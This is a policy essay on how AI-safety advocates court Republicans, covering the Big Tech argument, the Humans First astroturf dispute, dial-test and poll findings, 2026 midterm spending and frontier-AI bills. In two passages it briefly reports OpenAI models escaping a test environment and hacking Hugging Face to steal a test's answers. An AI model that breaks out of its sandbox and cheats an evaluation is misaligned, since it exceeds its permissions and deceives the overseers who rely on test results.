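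To illustrate his point, suppose an audit costs $10 million. A developer that spends $1 billion on training would pay an extra 1%, while one that spends $20 million would pay an extra 50%. CAIP's bill avoided this by exempting companies below its $1 billion threshold. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Rules that exempt those models leave part of the danger unaddressed, but extending the rules to them would impose the costs that Sacks complained about.

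A company can also profit from a true warning. Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, and he said the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks. A delay by Anthropic alone helps its rivals, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to shut them out.

Another difficulty is that many advocates who use the Big Tech argument, including Miller, cite AI executives' own warnings as evidence of danger. A listener who has just heard that these executives can't be trusted may ask why anyone should trust them about extinction. Advocates can answer that people rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own products, but that will not persuade Cruz or Scott, who think the warnings are good for business.

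*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) collected complaints about AI companies from both parties in October. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary". Administration officials were angry that Amodei had met with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The episode is a good argument for compulsory reporting, but it also made Anthropic a less persuasive advocate for it.

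Advocates therefore need messengers who don't stand to profit, such as parents, pastors and former employees. But Sacks questioned Coxon's resignation even though it meant giving up a lucrative job. Opponents have also questioned the advocacy groups by asking who funds them.

### Humans First and the astroturf charge

In January 2026, two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on AI risk, incorporated the group that became Humans First, and the center lent it money. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with progressive and conservative wings. Kremer led the conservative wing on Steinhauser's recommendation. She had run national Tea Party bus tours and helped organise the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol, so few people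 could question her loyalty to Trump.

Humans First was cross-party for about a month. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. She said the left and right talk to their supporters so differently that formal ties between them made trust difficult. Joe Allen, a regular on Bannon's *War Room* show who had helped create the group, left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

In May the group asked for much the same thing as CAIP. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release. They cited the risks of bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Unlike the objectors to the moratorium, they tied distrust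 of the companies directly to catastrophic risk.

Bannon and Steinhauser signed, along with around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* notes that Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has pushed for AI regulation for years, also signed. The prevailing White House view was still that light regulation would win the race with China.

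Critics had already accused Humans First of being astroturf, a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but that others organise and pay for. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel traced more than $12 million in funding for the Center for AI Safety to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel also said that "safety" was a polite word for censorship. He was using Kremer's own argument against her by blaming a Facebook billionaire.

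The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, said in *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruist donors and people behind Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion, and that 99.8% of their political giving had gone to Democrats. It also accused the movement of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

The $5.9 billion is a poor guide to spending on AI policy because it covers many other causes. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt of more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI, including research. The Bull Moose Project is also an interested party, since it wants federal preemption. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million.

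Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she did not know him and that he had not given to the center for several years. She also said the group had separated from the center before she joined. That timing is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which people at the center asked Steinhauser who could lead the conservative half. Humans First had also not repaid the center's loan by the summer, and Kremer declined to say how large it was. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the link.

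The Humans First protesters seem to have been genuine. The group planned protests against data centres in at least 13 places on July 18, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). At one in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people of varied politics standing in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. The local organiser had only learned that day about Kremer's part in January 6, and the protesters who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop a data centre in their town, which is weak evidence that they would support audits of frontier AI.

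Opponents of regulation also pay to recruit supporters. Build American AI, an industry-backed group, spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to help "beat China" by giving their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It then claimed at least 500,000 supporters. Schachtel himself advises Innovation Council, a pro-AI group that does not have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. The other side also takes money from the industry that these voters distrust. The only donor that Public First Action has disclosed is Anthropic, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises this.

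### One grievance, two policies

Distrust of Big Tech can lead people to very different positions, as two commentaries from the same technology centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, show. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, opposed preemption unless Congress passed federal standards first. Dorsey compared preemption to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, which Dorsey blamed for leaving social media companies unaccountable.

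Dorsey also used a version of the China argument. In China, 83% of people think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese government can order people to use AI, but the US government has to persuade them, so Dorsey argued that rules would help America compete by earning the public's trust. Most of the harms in the piece were familiar, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors.

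Seven months later, Swanson (2026) argued for lighter regulation in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*. Swanson also drew on the history of social media, but described dominant companies working with the government to "censor and propagandize". In Swanson's view, safety rules would bring that partnership back by protecting one or two leading AI companies from newcomers. Swanson instead favored competition, including from open models that anyone can download.

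Dorsey and Swanson disagree about what went wrong with social media. Dorsey thinks the law demanded too little of the companies, and Swanson thinks the companies and the government were too close. Steinhauser expressed both fears in his op-ed, since he also warned that Big Tech and "Big Government" might use advanced AI to watch Americans and silence dissent. An advocate could try to satisfy both camps with audits that cover only catastrophic risk, not speech, and exempt small firms.

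Swanson would probably still object, believing that safety advocates overestimate what AI can do. The piece mentions an OpenAI model that "broke containment" and says Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open model to repel the attack. Swanson offered this as proof that good AI can counter bad AI, but someone worried about loss of control would be more interested in how the OpenAI model got out.

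### The price of Bannon's support

Advocates who join Bannon's side of the party gain allies whom Republicans find hard to dismiss as liberals. Bannon helped kill the Cruz-Blackburn deal and now demands government approval of frontier models, a policy that even administration officials who favour testing have backed away from. Kremer believes that Trump "can be moved on issues" and that politicians will respond to a crowd that no company can buy. A group of researchers and former congressional staffers could not easily gather such a crowd.

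The alliance has yet to persuade Trump. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026). Nicastro also describes the White House and its supporters blaming effective altruism for doubts about AI.

It also puts off other possible supporters. Some progressives hesitated to join the New Jersey protest because of Humans First's politics. Nathan Leamer, who speaks for the industry's side, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, a line aimed at business-minded Republicans. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen told a hard-right audience in Dallas that September that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". The phrase may make loss of control vivid to that audience, but a safety group that repeats it also takes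 a side on immigration. Allen told Transformer that he had never been convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, which is the safety groups' central fear.

The biggest disagreement is over China. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington that month. Both attacked the power of the technology companies, but Sanders wanted a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). For an advocate who thinks domestic testing would remove most of the danger, Bannon's help is probably worth the drawbacks. But by working with him, an advocate who wants a binding agreement with Beijing, as Green-Lowe did, would strengthen a faction likely to oppose it.

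## Whether the pitch moves voters, lawmakers and elections

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the closest test of the pitch itself. It comes from Engagious, a research firm that also holds monthly focus groups of swing voters with Sago and Axios. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, focus groups in which people turn a dial to show their moment-by-moment reaction to a message. Conservative and liberal men and women took part.

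The script that worked best with all of them began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an AI system escaping its test environment, discussed catastrophic risk and ended with six proposals. The Energy Department would test AI systems, labs would have to report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch" for crises. The government would also tighten export controls on chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

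In July the firm cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives' response probably shouldn't surprise advocates who tell them not to trust technology executives.

In August the firm dropped the executives and described a real incident. A group of OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and hacked into the model host Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that people who had dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

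The incident may not explain all of the improvement. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. It had no control group and did not publish scores or the number of participants. It also did not name a client, so outsiders cannot tell who paid for the work or what result the client wanted.

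The firm also tested an optimistic script against regulation, which participants found weak. It listed failed arguments about health, food, the economy, energy and tutoring, but did not mention the race with China, the argument that Republican opponents of regulation use most. Some conservative men raised China without prompting from the script, worrying that American rules would not bind Beijing. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, but they were only a handful of men in a focus group, and the national poll in which most Republicans preferred that the United States act alone is stronger evidence.

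Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted government regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to the idea of more regulation. Green-Lowe had similarly found congressional offices more receptive to audits than to a pause. In July, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so advocates might win support for some safety rules without first convincing people that AI could cause a disaster. But as the firm described them, none of the six measures would let the government stop a company from releasing a model, the power CAIP thought audits needed.

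A larger message test also favours starting with familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They studied the general public, not Republicans in particular. Neither project ran the experiment needed to learn whether the conservative pitch works, which would randomly assign Republicans to hear the China argument, the Big Tech argument, the Hugging Face story or nothing about AI, and then ask all of them about mandatory testing.

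### Would Republicans vote on it?

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, ran a randomised experiment, but on a different question. It surveyed almost 6,200 people for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

The researchers first showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Some 44% of voters agreed with Josh Hawley's description of AI as working to "install a rich and powerful elite". For David Sacks's call to clear away red tape to help American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" had 60% agreement.

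Hiding the names kept people from siding with a politician they liked, so the result is mildly encouraging for the Big Tech argument. But these figures cover all voters, not just Republicans, and the quotations differed in tone and subject as well as in their view of regulation. Hawley was talking about workers and elites, so someone could agree with him without ever having thought about bioweapons.

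Another question, closer to catastrophic risk, asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent of voters chose a case in which an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% chose one in which it went rogue and shut down a power plant. About as many wanted penalties for a chatbot that persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Toscano and Stone found that support in the Republican states they studied tended to be above the national average. Voters evidently find a rogue AI plausible enough to justify penalties. However, it is easier to support punishing a company after a disaster than making it wait for a permit beforehand.

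In the experiment, each person read about one candidate for their district. The researchers randomly chose whether the candidate was a Republican or a Democrat and gave the candidate one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They then asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

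What each person read was chosen at random, so the groups should otherwise have been alike, and a difference between their answers can be attributed to the candidate's position. Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who supported liability for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they reacted badly to Republicans who supported preemption, but Republican voters in Democratic states favoured candidates who supported it.

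The experiment measures how a position affects what people say about a candidate they know almost nothing else about. In a real election, voters also know about the economy, immigration and the candidate's opponent. Toscano and Stone themselves advised taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt". They also did not test a candidate who wanted audits of frontier AI, and parents who would punish a company for hurting a child may have no opinion about such audits.

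The finding on preemption warrants particular caution. The researchers sorted the states into three groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, and a pattern found this way is more likely to be a fluke than one predicted in advance. The survey's three positions, two candidate parties, three kinds of state and two kinds of voter also make 36 combinations, so an even split would leave only about 170 people in each. In a group that size, chance alone can move a percentage by seven or eight points either way. The institute had also publicly opposed preemption before running the survey, though it said it had tried to word the questions neutrally.

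In Politico's May poll, 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set the rules for AI, and 24% preferred the states. This is compatible with Republican opposition to preemption if these voters want federal rules but object to blocking state rules when there are no federal ones to replace them.

### The 2026 midterms

In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Its network also runs Jobs and Democracy, a political committee that supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, one that supports Republicans. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action at $40 million.

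Most of the Republicans whom Defending Our Values backed in contested races lost in November, including Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception. The Democrats the network backed won, among them Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. Gage concluded that the bet on Republicans who share populist worries about Big Tech "did not pay off this year".

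That is a fair judgment of the spending, but it is weak evidence about the message, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If a Republican was going to lose by six points and adverts about AI safety cut the margin to four, the adverts would have worked well but the candidate would still have lost.

Republicans backed by the other side of the AI debate did no better. Leading the Future, a network funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports preemption. It backed Republicans in three competitive races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. If voters had been rejecting candidates because of their safety-minded backers, these three might have done better.

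Ricketts's victory is no easier to interpret. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. The result therefore can't be credited to a message about AI. White also shows how backing likely winners can make a group's overall record misleading. Fairshake, the largest crypto committee, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

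Republican primaries would make a better test, because both candidates belong to the same party and a Democratic wave cannot decide the result. Researchers could also measure how far each backed candidate finished above or below the usual Republican vote, then compare that with the results of similar candidates who got no help. Public First focused on its opponents' losses, calling the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

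Democrats were also using the Big Tech argument against Republicans. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with adverts about AI or holding technology companies to account, and estimated that campaigns had spent $60 million on these adverts. From 2020 to 2024 it had found only two such adverts that mentioned Big Tech. One of the new adverts attacked Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, took the spending as proof that the message works, since campaigns test their adverts before airing them. But it published its count before the election results were known, and campaigns can misjudge even a message they have tested carefully.

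This advertising could help or hurt the conservative pitch. Some Republicans may want to regulate the companies so that Democrats can no longer attack their party over the issue. Others may come to see any criticism of Big Tech as a Democratic talking point. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* had already reported in September that voters gave Democrats a significant advantage on AI.

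### Few Republican sponsors

Republican voters say they want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, and a majority of Republicans, think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Star-Telegram reported that 64% of Republicans in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release.

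Very few Republicans in Congress have put their names to anything like that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of the start of December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Leading Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Celeste Maloy |
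| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | None |

The table understates Republican interest. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte of California introduced the original FRONTIER Act, and Republican Scott Franklin of Florida was among its first cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill with independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the new version. Hawley had gone further in September 2025, when he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require the Energy Department to test developers' advanced AI.

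Obernolte's version promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws, and the June draft behind it would have blocked state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Some Republicans may accept audits only in exchange for preemption, or they may object to the government's new power to block models. Obernolte's absence fits either explanation.

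Counting sponsors is also a crude measure of support. The SAFE AI Act is a draft only days old, and few Democrats lead these bills either. Recorded votes would be more informative, but House leaders have not held any on this subject. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium shows only that senators would not stop states from acting.

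### Why lawmakers trail their voters

The White House gave Republicans a good reason to stay away from the pitch. After the AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and again cited the race with China (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had made a similar case in July, writing in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that the race depended on smart policy rather than government control.

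By December, though, the administration was doing much of what it had argued against. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also noted that the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a release, would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Republicans who had only been waiting for the president could now sponsor an audit bill with much less risk, but those who think the White House is already handling the problem may see no need for a law, even though the next president could drop the policy. If Republican sponsors are still this scarce in a few months, loyalty to Trump's old position will no longer explain the shortage.

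Donors are a less convincing explanation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry-backed committees set out to punish lawmakers who pushed for AI rules. Fear of those committees may have kept some Republicans quiet before November, but Leading the Future then lost every competitive general-election race it entered. By Gage's figures, committees on the safety and populist side outspent the pro-industry ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Much of the safety and populist money went to defeating Republicans, though, so it gave them little reason to feel protected. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028.

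Republicans also have reason to worry about being associated with AI safety groups. In September, online critics revived the charge that these groups are astroturf, and a Republican who sponsors a safety bill can expect to hear it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found industry insiders and political groups promoting the charge, and wrote that it had persuaded several politicians and even the White House.

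Distrust of government agencies may be a cause, but the evidence for it among conservative voters is mixed. Conservatives in the dial tests expressed it, but in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 57% of Trump's MAGA supporters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, while 63% of all voters were not. MAGA supporters probably had Trump's government in mind. Members of Congress may distrust a new agency more than their voters do, because they have to think about who will run it after Trump leaves.

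Low salience, meaning that voters hold an opinion but do not care enough to act on it, probably matters more. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters by an unnamed pollster, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse. More Republicans thought Trump put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%). But only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, while 40% approved and 42% were unsure. Most Republicans who wanted safety first therefore did not disapprove of his policy, and a member of Congress could reasonably expect the same leniency.

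AI as a whole now matters to many voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But those measures were about what companies could build near people's homes. A Republican can respond by opposing a data centre without regulating the AI models it runs.

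Low salience and the White House's position together explain most of the gap. Voters rarely punish members of Congress over frontier AI, so members are free to follow the president, who until recently opposed new rules. Some Republicans now think the party cannot count on voters to keep overlooking the issue. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in December that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Many of his colleagues could agree with that and still disagree about whether the safeguards should be mandatory.
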